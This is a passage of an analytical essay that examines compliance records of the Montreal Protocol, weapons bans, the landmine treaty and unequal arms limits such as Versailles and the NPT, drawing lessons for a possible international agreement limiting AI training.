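Other evidence suggests that the money helped bring countries in. The parties gave the Fund an initial three-year budget of $160 million and agreed to add up to $80 million if China and India joined. DeSombre credits the Fund with making universal participation possible. She gives the voting rule a smaller role, saying that it helped convince each group that the other would not control the decisions.

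The vote may have mattered because it made the promise of money believable. If donors alone had run the Fund, they could have cut the payments or added conditions once China had closed its factories. A government that valued its vote for this reason was acting out of self-interest.

From the start, developing countries' duty to comply was also partly conditional on payment. The London text states that their capacity to meet their obligations will depend on the promised money and technology. A country that receives too little can notify the treaty's secretariat, and the other parties can't start non-compliance proceedings against it until they have met to consider its case.

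The trade ban probably did more to persuade countries that depended on foreign suppliers or customers. South Korea, a large exporter of manufactured goods, joined in 1992 and did not draw on the Fund. Once China and India had joined, the remaining non-members had few places to buy the chemicals. Paying the countries that the ban could not hurt therefore made the ban more effective against everyone else.

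### Russia's missed deadline

In the mid-1990s, several countries that had joined the Montreal Protocol with few complaints could not comply with it. The most important was Russia, which had inherited its membership from the Soviet Union. Soviet negotiators had taken part in the 1987 talks and won a special clause that let them count output from factories already under construction. Having had a say in the rules did little to help Russia comply once its economy collapsed.

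The Implementation Committee, made up of ten governments, dealt with such cases. Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, describes its approach as pragmatic because it tried to help countries comply and avoided assigning blame. In its early years, the committee mostly sought missing data. It invited 16 countries that had persistently failed to report to explain why. Four did not cooperate, and half of those it questioned brought data to the meeting or sent some shortly before. The threat of losing money from the Fund seems to have worked faster, but it was used only once, against Mauritania, with almost immediate results.

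In 1995 Russia, Belarus, Ukraine, Bulgaria and Poland warned the other parties that they expected to break the limits. Developed countries had to stop producing and consuming CFCs by January 1996, apart from some exempted uses. Russia asked for about five more years. The treaty classed all five as developed countries, so they could not use the Multilateral Fund. The Global Environment Facility, a separate international fund, agreed to pay for the necessary projects, but only if the Implementation Committee approved each country's plan for returning to compliance. The Committee would then regularly review their progress.

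That December, despite Russia's objections, the parties adopted a decision that supported international aid to the country but restricted its exports of the chemicals. Smuggling was already a serious problem, and DeSombre reports that much of the illegal supply may have come from Russian factories. In some American ports, smuggled CFCs were second in value only to smuggled narcotics. Russia stopped producing CFCs at the end of 2000, after foreign donors paid to close factories.

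This case could support Chayes and Chayes's view that most breaches result from ambiguity and incapacity, since Russia lacked the means to comply until it received help from abroad. But the help came with conditions, and the parties limited Russia's trade against its will. Victor found evidence of the Committee's own influence only where countries could comply fairly easily.

Russia's case is some evidence that a fair procedure helps. Russia announced in advance that it would not comply, whereas the Soviet Union had falsified its whaling records for years. Having a committee that offered to discuss the problem probably made it easier to be honest. But Russia also had to admit the problem to qualify for the money, so its honesty is only weak evidence that it felt obliged to obey.

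### Hidden production of CFC-11

The most serious known case of secret cheating involved CFC-11, a gas once used to make insulating foam. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006, so the amount in the atmosphere should have kept falling steadily. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 per cent, and concluded that someone was probably making the gas again. Differences between the northern and southern hemispheres and measurements in Hawaii suggested that the source was in eastern Asia.

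That summer the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, reported that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces had admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives, in foam. In 2019 Matthew Rigby, Sunyoung Park and colleagues used measurements from a South Korean and a Japanese island to locate much of the rise more precisely. Emissions from eastern China had grown by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. The rest remained unexplained, partly because no stations were close enough to detect emissions from large parts of the world.

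The Chinese government inspected foam makers and closed illegal production sites, though it disputed how much they could have produced. The treaty's members asked their scientific panels to investigate and pressed China for information. Global emissions fell by about a quarter between 2018 and 2019, and those from eastern China returned to roughly their level before the rise.

The episode is a problem for premise 3, that fairness affects states and companies as it does people. China had a vote and had received large sums from the Fund, including through a $150 million agreement to shut down its CFC production. The owner of a small foam factory had taken no part in the voting or the funding, and could save money by breaking the rule. The treaty's procedures may have made the Chinese government feel obliged to comply, but they gave the owner little reason to feel the same.

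It also bears on premise 4, about cheating that is hard to detect. No one had reported the breach, and although it was detectable in the atmosphere, scientists took about five years to announce the rise and another year to locate much of it. An illegal training run would not leave a gas that neighbouring countries could measure, so inspectors would have to look for chips, electricity use or informants. Taking five years to detect one would probably be too long.

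### Lighter duties in other treaties

The ozone treaty is one case, so it can't show whether treaties with differentiated obligations generally have better compliance. *Regime design and cooperation* (Castro, 2013) examined that question using a database in which experts had coded 23 international environmental regimes, divided into 172 observations. The experts judged whether members had generally complied, whether the regime had caused them to comply, and whether it had eased the environmental problem.

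Castro compared agreements that put their members in separate categories with agreements that did not. Separate categories increased the estimated likelihood of compliance by 15 per cent for an average agreement and by 24 per cent on average across all agreements. But they also reduced the estimated likelihood that an agreement helped solve the problem, by 30 and 26 per cent on the same two measures. If a treaty requires less of some countries, they can comply more easily, but the treaty may achieve less. Downs and colleagues raise this concern about shallow agreements.

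These estimates are uncertain because Castro had only 66 to 88 observations for compliance, and the effect was significant at the usual level in three of the six models that tested it. The finding about problem-solving was weaker still. Separate categories are also a poor measure of fairness because they include the Antarctic Treaty's division between countries that can vote and countries that can't, which most people would call less fair.

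Her results for particular measures offer little support for copying the ozone treaty piece by piece. Differences in how countries had to carry out their duties, a category that includes later deadlines, had no significant effect on compliance. Funds that compensated countries for their costs were associated with lower compliance in one model, though the association disappeared where members were in separate categories. Such funds may be more common in agreements that are hard to keep, which would make them look harmful even if they helped.

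Funding for developing countries to take part comes closer to procedural fairness, since a country can't have much say if it can't afford to attend the talks. Agreements that provided this funding attracted about 17.5 per cent more of the relevant states. They did not have significantly better compliance, and they were less likely to solve the problem, a result Castro found difficult to explain. This funding may therefore bring countries into an agreement without changing what they do afterwards.

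### Less money and an unexplained gas

The treaty now faces a test of whether its members will keep complying when the payments shrink. Many manufacturers replaced ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't deplete the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. In 2016 the parties agreed to phase down HFCs too, in the Kigali Amendment. allAfrica's *Rwanda* reported that 176 of the 198 parties had ratified it by November 2026. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) states that almost all parties have met their first targets and that world production and consumption of HFCs fell in 2024.

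In 2025 the United States repeatedly told the other parties that the Fund's last budget had been too high, according to EIA's *An urgent need to reduce emissions*. It also said that the Fund's committee was unlikely to approve spending much more than half of the money. The parties settled the next budget in Kigali in November 2026.

| Period | Total budget | New contributions |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–2023 | $540 million | $475 million |
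| 2024–2026 | $965 million | – |
| 2027–2029 | $695 million | $360 million |

The Multilateral Fund's total for 2021–2023 is 28 per cent below the previous one, and nearly half of it is money carried over, according to IISD's *Montreal Protocol Concludes Multilateral Fund Replenishment Talks*. An earlier allAfrica report noted that the treaty's expert panel had estimated developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion. They will receive little more than half of the lower figure.

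If developing countries have complied mainly because of the money, some of them should now start to miss their targets or ask for delays. DeSombre describes an early example from 1999, when Malaysia said it would have to postpone its planned CFC phase-out until more funding was available. If developing countries stay on schedule, a sense of obligation might be part of the reason, but so might cheaper equipment or an expert panel's overestimate of the costs.

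Monitoring is weaker. HFC-23 is a by-product of making another refrigerant, and the Kigali Amendment requires factories to destroy it as far as practicable. The 2025 meeting heard that emissions inferred from the atmosphere exceed those in reports and estimates from the ground by 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). A tonne of HFC-23 warms the climate about 14,800 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide over a century. The unexplained emissions are therefore equivalent to 140 to 200 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with the 78 million tonnes that a UN official said the Fund's HFC investments had helped avoid.

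The parties responded by authorising up to $100,000 in 2026 for work towards new monitoring sites in countries that volunteer to host them. Some delegates questioned the purpose of asking the panels for another report. The discrepancy was still unresolved when the parties met in Kigali a year later. Almost every country can meet its reported targets while a large quantity of a controlled gas goes unexplained, so the official compliance record probably makes the treaty look more successful than it is.

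### What an AI agreement could copy

DeSombre calls the ozone treaty "remarkable, but a particular one", and argues that negotiators should draw lessons from it carefully. The treaty covered a limited set of industrial chemicals, and the rich countries most worried about the damage were also causing most of it, so they could do a great deal by regulating their own companies. In AI, by contrast, the governments most worried about dangerous systems may have no company capable of building one.

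An AI agreement could share benefits as the Montreal Protocol did. Richer countries might offer computing time, trained staff or medical AI systems to poorer ones that accept the limits. This could persuade many governments to join, which would leave developers fewer places to escape the rules. It would do much less to persuade the United States or China, whose participation matters most. The Multilateral Fund's three-year budget would not pay for one of the largest AI data centres.

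An AI treaty could easily give some countries later deadlines, but this would be riskier than it was for CFCs. A country with few specialists might reasonably get five extra years to set up a licensing office. If its limit on training were also delayed, it could legally train systems that other members had judged too dangerous. DeSombre shows how countries can exploit such a delay. In 1996 China asked the Fund to pay for converting one plant that made halons, which are ozone-depleting chemicals used in fire extinguishers, while it was building more of them. The Fund later stopped paying for this kind of project. Extra halon production slows the ozone layer's recovery, but a single training run might cause the harm that an AI treaty is meant to prevent.

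A ban on selling advanced chips to non-members is the closest equivalent of Article 4. Few companies can make these chips, so members could probably enforce the ban at first. To work like Article 4, it would have to end when a country joined or showed that it was keeping to the limits. American controls on chip exports to China have no such provision, and a government that expects to remain cut off whatever it does has little reason to comply. The ban would weaken as China learned to make better chips itself, just as the ozone treaty's ban did little to persuade countries with their own CFC factories.

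Substitutes are harder to reproduce. DeSombre shows that cheap alternatives to CFCs did not already exist when the ozone treaty was negotiated, although people often credit them for its success. DuPont, the largest American producer, stopped looking for new substitutes at the start of the 1980s and resumed only in 1986, when negotiations made regulation likely. Many substitutes cost five to ten times as much as the CFCs they replaced. The treaty guaranteed a market for them, and taxes on CFCs narrowed the price gap. The US tax rose from $1.37 a pound in 1990 to $5.35 in 1995.

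Companies that lost their CFC business could earn money by selling substitutes. American producers supported an international treaty because they expected strict laws at home and wanted their foreign competitors to face the same costs. Some AI developers might also support a treaty so that their competitors face the same costs. But a developer that had to stop at a fixed amount of computation would have no substitute to sell unless researchers found a safer way to build equally capable systems. A treaty might encourage them to look for one, as the Montreal Protocol did with CFC substitutes, though nobody can be sure that one exists.

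The small number of producers may not last either. Only a few companies now build the most capable AI systems, much as a few chemical companies dominated CFC production. But the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls as training methods improve, and anyone can copy a published model. Negotiators might begin with a handful of companies and, within a few years, be trying to control hundreds of smaller ones that had no say in the rules.

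## Equal arms treaties that were broken

Unlike the Montreal Protocol, which asked less of poorer countries, several arms control agreements are nondiscriminatory, meaning that they put the same duties on every party. The conventions on biological weapons, chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions each ban a type of weapon for all their members, however powerful. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is different because it lets five countries keep their weapons. If equal treatment were enough to secure compliance when the stakes are high and cheating is hard to detect, as premise 4 would suggest, the four bans should have some of the best records in arms control. Most of their members have kept them, but a few that are powerful or face threats have cheated or left.

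### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In 1968 Britain, which had given up its biological weapons, proposed a separate treaty to ban them. The United States renounced its own biological weapons in November 1969. The Soviet Union opposed the British proposal until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) notes that the two governments removed on-site inspections and a ban on research from the British draft. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in March 1975, with the Soviet Union as one of its three depositaries, the governments that keep a treaty's official documents.

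Johnson (2013), in *Arms Control and Disarmament Diplomacy*, calls the convention a "bilaterally managed treaty in multilateral clothing". Most members had little say in the text, but the Soviet Union had as much say as any government could expect. If having a say and accepting equal duties made governments comply, the Soviet Union should have been one of the most compliant members.

The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention from the start. At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. Three ministries and a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat ran 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, and the military tested weapons on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight factories were ready to produce thousands of tons of biological agents within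 a year if the leadership expected a major war. By 1990 the programme had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them.

Nobody has fully explained why the Soviet leadership did this. It may have thought the Americans were cheating too. After 1969, as part of an American effort to mislead Soviet intelligence, a double agent passed on false messages that the United States had kept a secret programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* suggests that this deception may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief. Leitenberg, who interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists, concluded that it did not affect the decision. If the belief did matter, Soviet leaders would have seen the equal ban as unequal in practice, and the United States had no inspections to prove them wrong.

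The lack of inspections also protected the Soviet programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. From 1984 the United States publicly accused it every year of violating the convention. Much stronger evidence came in October 1989, more than 14 years after the convention took effect, when Vladimir Pasechnik, director of a major Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. American and British leaders and officials raised the programme with the Soviet government up to fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Soviet documents show that Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme, but he repeatedly denied it existed.

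### Russia's admission and the failed protocol

In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the president of newly independent Russia, admitted under American pressure that the biological weapons programme had existed, and ordered an end to offensive research. Russian officials confirmed it at a meeting in Moscow that September. In a joint statement with the U.S. and UK governments, Russia said it had closed its testing site, halved the staff of its military biological programmes and cut their research funding by 30 per cent. It also invited foreign experts to visit a suspect institute in St Petersburg. *Russia Commits to End Biological Weapons Program* (Dybvik, 1992) quotes an American official who was not sure that even the Russians at the meeting knew everything that had happened.

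American and British experts had visited five sites by April 1994, none of them military, according to Hansard (1994), the British parliamentary record. Talks on access to military laboratories ended without success in 1996. Western aid paid to convert many of the civilian sites to other work, which opened them up, but Leitenberg reported in 2014 that three Defence Ministry laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

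The U.S. State Department (2025) judges that Russia absorbed the Soviet biological weapons programme instead of dismantling it, and that the programme continues. Russia denies this. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* explains that the country's large drug and biotechnology industries have equipment and expertise that could also serve a weapons programme, which makes the dispute hard to settle from outside.

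From 1995 to 2001, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have required governments to declare certain laboratories and accept visits and investigations. The talks collapsed after the Bush administration rejected the draft in July 2001. The administration argued that inspections would not catch a determined cheat, because a weapons laboratory can look like a legitimate one, and that they would expose the secrets of drug companies and American biodefence research.

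The first objection is reasonable, but the alternative was no inspections at all. Arms Control Wonk's 2005 blog post *1972 Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* points out that the United States had blocked a protocol that might have shown whether its accusations against Russia were true. A long negotiation in which many countries had a say did not persuade the most powerful one to accept the result.

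A member of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, but Russia has a veto there, as the Soviet Union did, so a ban that binds all members equally is enforced unequally. Honest members also have no reliable way to clear themselves. In May 2026 a Russian diplomat accused Germany of running a military biological programme in Ukraine. The Russian International Affairs Council's *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind* argues that, without verification, the convention is becoming a forum for political accusations.

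### What chemical weapons inspectors caught and missed

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, imposes the same ban on every member and provides for inspections. Johnson describes its negotiations as largely following the principle of non-discrimination. Members must declare any chemical weapons they have and destroy them under the supervision of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

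Eight countries declared stockpiles under the Chemical Weapons Convention, totaling about 72,000 tonnes. Russia finished destroying the largest, 40,000 tonnes, in September 2017, and the United States destroyed the last of the declared weapons in July 2023. The treaty may not have caused all of this destruction. The United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed in 1990 to destroy most of their chemical weapons, and Western governments paid for some of the work in Russia.

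Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under the threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and other countries helped remove and destroy them. But Syrian forces continued to use chemical weapons. International investigators blamed them for a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and a chlorine attack on Douma in 2018, among others.

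OPCW experts found gaps in Syria's declaration but could not make the government explain them. After the government fell in December 2024, the organisation estimated that more than 100 sites might have been involved in the programme, several times as many as Syria had declared. Chlorine is even harder to control than sarin, because it has many civilian uses and the convention bans it only as a weapon. Syria joined the convention under threat, so its record is weak evidence of how governments behave when they accept an equal ban freely.

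Russia's case is more relevant, because it joined without such a threat. In March 2018, six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile, attackers in England poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter with Novichok, a nerve agent that Soviet scientists developed. Another Novichok agent nearly killed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* reports that the State Department concluded that Russia keeps an undeclared chemical weapons programme and was responsible for both attacks. In February 2026, European governments said that Navalny, who died in prison in 2024, had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin found in certain frogs. Russia denies these accusations.

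The OPCW identified the nerve agents used in the 2018 and 2020 attacks, but its inspections had not revealed where the agents came from. Inspectors can count thousands of tonnes of shells much more easily than they can find a few grams of poison in a laboratory. The convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of a suspect site, but nobody did in its first 25 years. Stricker (2026), writing for an American think tank that favours a hard line on Russia, calls for inspections of suspect Russian sites and for suspending Russia's voting rights if it refuses.

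### Leaving the landmine treaty

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 came from unusually open negotiations. Governments that wanted a complete ban worked with campaign groups and held their own talks when the established forums made little progress. The treaty bans its members from using, making, storing or transferring antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or disturbs them.

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland announced that they wanted to leave the Ottawa Treaty. Baltic Sentinel's *Baltic states and Poland withdraw from Ottawa Treaty on anti-personnel mines* reports that they cited a significant increase in the military threat to NATO countries bordering Russia and Belarus. Finland also decided to leave. The Baltic withdrawals took effect in December 2025, and those of Poland and Finland in early 2026. These were the first withdrawals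 in the treaty's history.

These governments blamed Russia and did not complain about how the treaty was made. StratPost's *Finland Exits Ottawa Anti-Landmines Treaty* notes that Finland still supports the treaty's humanitarian goals. Finland had complied with the treaty, destroying about a million mines after it joined in 2012. It now plans to start producing a million new ones in 2028, while Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

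Lithuania also left the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans weapons that scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Its withdrawal took effect in March 2025. The other four countries had never joined it.

Ukraine could not legally leave the landmine treaty during a war, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty's operation. The other members replied that the treaty doesn't allow suspension. Human Rights Watch, which helped found the campaign for the ban, reports in *Landmines* (2026) that Ukraine has since produced and used new mines, dropping some of them from drones.

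The members responded mildly to the withdrawals. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) describes how they expressed "regret" in the final report of their December meeting, and how some delegations acknowledged the departing countries' security concerns. New Zealand, speaking for four other countries, complained that the text was too weak. This is evidence against the idea that a state will seriously damage its reputation by abandoning a fair treaty, at least if it leaves openly and its neighbour is dangerous.

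Of the six NATO members that share a land border with Russia, only Norway stayed in the landmine treaty. Norway hosted the final negotiations and was among the treaty's first members, whereas the five that left joined between 2003 and 2012. This fits the idea that governments are more loyal to rules they helped write. But Norway may also have had less use for mines, because its border with Russia is short and in the Arctic.

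Lebanon also joined the Mine Ban Treaty while under attack, in May 2026, after citing its security situation as an obstacle since the early 2000s (Human Rights Watch, *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty*, 2026). Mines and other leftover explosives had killed at least 167 people there between 2015 and 2024, so Lebanon had more reason than most countries to want a ban. It said it had never made or exported antipersonnel mines.

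### How many members never cheated

Most members of these treaties have no public finding against them.

| Treaty | Members counted | Violations, concerns and withdrawals | Members with none of these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 186 at the end of 2024 | The United States found Russia and North Korea in violation and had concerns about China and Iran | 182 (98%) |
| Chemical weapons | 193 | The United States found Iran, Myanmar, Russia and Syria in breach in 2022 | 189 (98%) |
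| Landmines | 166 before the withdrawals | Five left, and Ukraine broke the ban | 160 (96%) |

The first two rows rely on the judgments of one government, which is a rival of most of those it accuses. They also count only recent findings, so they leave out older cases such as the secret biological weapons programmes that Iraq and South Africa had before the mid-1990s. There are also unconfirmed reports of new mines on the border between Thailand and Cambodia, both parties to the landmine treaty.

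A member with no finding against it may also have escaped attention. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have agreed to exchange information about their laboratories every year, but in 2024 only a little over 110 did so, and about 75 sent nothing.

The larger problem is the selection effect, because most of these countries never wanted biological or chemical weapons and so resemble the 60 willing states in the earlier example. Even among the biological convention's three depositaries, the United States and Britain had given up their programmes before they signed. The Soviet Union, the only one with a programme it wanted to keep, violated the convention.

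### Three explanations

A sceptic could argue from the Soviet case that fairness doesn't matter in security. It is the best evidence for that view, because the Soviet government had equal duties and a large say in the text. Ford (2020), in *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, finds that Moscow's violations closely followed the level of international tension over 35 years, and that concern about them fell after the Cold War and grew as rivalry returned. The terms of a treaty such as the biological weapons ban stayed the same throughout, so their fairness can't explain the changes.

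Fairness may still have some effect. The United States never joined the landmine treaty, yet for many years it made no new antipersonnel mines and, apart from one incident in Afghanistan in 2002, used none. The ban's wide acceptance may have influenced the United States, or the country may have had little need for mines. It reversed the policy in December 2025, so any influence was limited.

Another explanation is that fairness matters but needs verification. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention both ban a whole class of weapons for all members, but only the chemical one has inspectors. Russia destroyed 40,000 tonnes of weapons under the chemical convention and is accused of hiding a much smaller programme. The Soviet Union hid dozens of facilities while it belonged to the biological convention. The comparison is imperfect, because the chemical convention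 began when Russia's relations with the West were unusually good. Still, verification probably affects fairness itself, because a government that can't see what its rivals are doing can't know whether duties that are equal on paper are equal in practice.

Detecting treaty violations is not enough if no one responds to them. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Susan Koch, a former American arms control official, said in *Challenging the Arms Control Mythology* (Trachtenberg, 2026) that Soviet leaders expected the United States to find the radar but assumed it would not insist on compliance. The United States did insist for more than six years, and the Soviet Union eventually admitted the violation and dismantled enough of the radar to make it useless.

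The American response to a later breach was weaker. In 2008, Russia began testing a missile that violated a 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles for both countries. The United States learned of the tests soon afterwards, but did not publicly declare a violation until 2014 and left the treaty only in 2019. Ford told the same symposium that some European allies were reluctant to acknowledge the breach because they feared the treaty would end.

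The landmine withdrawals suggest a further explanation, that equal duties don't seem fair when a dangerous rival stays outside the treaty. Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel* counts 35 states outside the treaty, including Russia, China and the United States. Finland had the same duties as every other member, but Russia, its neighbour, had none. More inspections of members would not have changed that. Yet Russia was already outside when Finland joined, so its absence became intolerable only after it invaded Ukraine. This explanation also can't account for the Soviet biological weapons programme, since the United States belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention and was complying with it.

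Verification and whether rivals stayed outside the treaty explain more of these cases than the view that fairness is irrelevant. But these two factors also mean that premise 4 fails if it requires equal treatment alone to be enough for compliance. None of the cases clearly shows a government giving up a weapon it badly wanted because it thought the rules were fair. An equal cap on AI training would be most vulnerable if China or the United States stayed out, or if neither could verify the other's compliance.

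The easier a breach is to detect, the less governments would have to take on trust. A very large training run needs thousands of advanced chips for months, and satellites can often spot the buildings that hold them. It is much harder to tell from outside whether those chips are training a forbidden system or running a permitted one, just as a vaccine factory can look like a weapons factory. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concludes that governments could eventually check compliance in several largely independent ways, but that many of the necessary technologies don't exist yet or still need testing. Until those technologies are ready, governments would have to rely heavily on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers, who might reveal a breach within weeks or, as in the Soviet case, only after many years.

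## Arms limits that were unequal or imposed

An arms limit can be unequal, imposed on a government, or both. In 1922 Japan freely signed a naval treaty that allowed it three-fifths as much battleship tonnage as Britain or the United States, so its limit was unequal but not imposed. The limits on Germany after the First World War were both unequal and imposed.

If unfairness makes governments break rules, unequal or imposed arms limits should have worse compliance records than the equal bans on biological weapons and landmines. Some do, but others restrained the countries they applied to for many years.

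### Germany under the Treaty of Versailles

The Allies gave German delegates the text of the Treaty of Versailles in May 1919. The Germans could comment in writing but not negotiate face to face, and they signed in June after the Allies threatened to resume the war. The treaty cut the German army to 100,000 long-serving volunteers and banned conscription, tanks, submarines, military aircraft and poison gas. It also barred German forces from the Rhineland, next to France.

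Several hundred Allied officers inspected German barracks and factories from 1920 to early 1927. They supervised the destruction of more than four million rifles and tens of thousands of artillery pieces. But German liaison officers travelled with the inspectors and could warn sites of upcoming visits. Inspections largely stopped for more than a year after French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr in 1923 over unpaid reparations.

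Germany began evading the limits almost immediately. The treaty abolished the general staff, so the army recreated it as the "Troop Office". From 1922 a German-backed firm in the Netherlands designed submarines, and a few years later German pilots began training at a secret base in the Soviet Union. These efforts preserved skills more than they added strength. When Hitler took power in 1933, the army still had only about 100,000 men.

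The Allied inspectors left Germany in 1927, and the last occupying troops left in 1930. In March 1935 Hitler announced that Germany had an air force and would reintroduce conscription. Britain, France and Italy protested, but three months later Britain signed an agreement that accepted a German navy 35 per cent as large as its own. No one used force when German troops entered the Rhineland in 1936.

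The Treaty of Versailles presented German disarmament as a step towards limits for all nations. Other powers never made comparable cuts, and German politicians of nearly every party complained about this. In December 1932 the main powers accepted in principle that Germany should have equal rights, but Hitler withdrew Germany from the disarmament talks in October 1933. Resentment made rearmament popular, though Hitler's plans for conquest went so far beyond equality that he would probably have broken an equal treaty too.

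### Iraq under Resolution 687

In April 1991, after an American-led coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council passed Resolution 687. It required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres and its nuclear weapons programme. Iraq could not freely sell oil until it complied. Its government called the terms unjust but accepted them within days.

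Iraq then resisted for years. In June 1991 its soldiers fired warning shots while inspectors filmed trucks carrying nuclear equipment, and in September they held an inspection team in a Baghdad car park for four days. Until 1995, Iraq denied that it had made biological weapons. Inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and did not return until November 2002.

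The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003, largely on the grounds that it still had banned weapons. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for them, found no stockpiles. It concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and secretly destroyed most of its undeclared chemical weapons that year. Johnson likewise judges that the UN resolutions had substantially disarmed the country. The Survey Group also concluded that Saddam Hussein wanted to rebuild his weapons programmes once sanctions ended. Hurd would expect this of a government that complies only because it is coerced.

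Iraq's disarmament lasted because outside governments kept up the pressure. They maintained sanctions for twelve years, and American and British aircraft patrolled Iraqi airspace and repeatedly bombed targets. For more than seven years, inspectors could make surprise visits and use cameras and a spy plane. Iraq's own oil revenue eventually paid for much of their work. After 1919, by contrast, the United States never ratified the Treaty of Versailles, Britain wanted German trade to recover, and France was reluctant to act alone after the Ruhr. Germany was also a great industrial power, while Iraq was a defeated country with few allies. An AI limit imposed on China would more closely resemble the German case.

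The sanctions caused severe hardship for Iraqi civilians. They also failed to reassure the governments that imposed them, because Iraq had obstructed inspectors so often that few believed it when it said the weapons were gone. Four years without inspectors is also a short test of whether Iraq would have rearmed, since Germany waited eight years after its inspectors left before it openly broke its limits.

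### The naval ratio of 5:5:3

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 ended a race to build battleships. It allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3, while France and Italy accepted smaller shares. Japanese negotiators had wanted 70 per cent of the American figure, but American codebreakers read their telegrams and learned that their government would accept 60. Japan agreed to the lower figure, and in return Britain and the United States agreed not to strengthen most of their bases in the western Pacific.

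The Japanese navy was divided over the ratio. Its chief negotiator, Katō Tomosaburō, thought Japan would lose an unrestricted race against the much larger American economy. Other officers saw it as an insult and a danger. The dispute worsened in 1930, when a treaty signed in London applied a similar ratio to heavy cruisers. A nationalist shot the prime minister who had accepted that treaty, and in 1933 and 1934 the navy forced many officers who supported the treaties to retire. As people who had taken part in the negotiations lost influence, few people were left to defend the limits.

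In 1934 Japan demanded the same naval limits as Britain and the United States. When both refused, Japan gave the two years' notice required to leave the Washington treaty, which expired at the end of 1936. Until then, its members mostly kept to the battleship limits, even though the treaty provided for no inspections. However, Japan and Italy built cruisers heavier than they admitted.

The ratio gave Japanese opponents of arms control a grievance that they used for more than a decade. But equality might not have kept Japan in the treaty. By 1934 it had seized Manchuria and left the League of Nations, and its leaders wanted freedom to expand in China. People also disagreed about whether equal tonnage would be fair. Britain and the United States had to spread their fleets across several oceans, so an equal Japanese navy would have dominated the western Pacific.

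### The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is more unequal than the Washington treaty, because it allows five countries to keep nuclear weapons and bars all other members from having any. The others must also accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they have a right to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promise in Article VI to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

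The United States and the Soviet Union controlled the drafting of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty by submitting identical texts. Johnson reports that non-nuclear states secured a promise on disarmament and the right to civilian nuclear technology, but that India and others attacked the treaty as discriminatory. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

Despite this, the treaty has 191 parties, according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026). The IAEA's board has formally found six of them in breach of their inspection agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Syria and Iran. That is about 3 per cent, similar to the share of members accused of violating the equal bans. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that only North Korea has withdrawn and that no country has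 built nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections.

The selection effect could explain much of this record, since most members never wanted nuclear weapons. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* also describes members that wanted weapons but joined under pressure from allies, and members that joined under one government and regretted it under the next. From outside, both would look like members that never wanted weapons, because a government that wants them has good reason to hide it. Of 13 statistical studies, six linked membership to less proliferation, and seven had mixed results or found no significant link.

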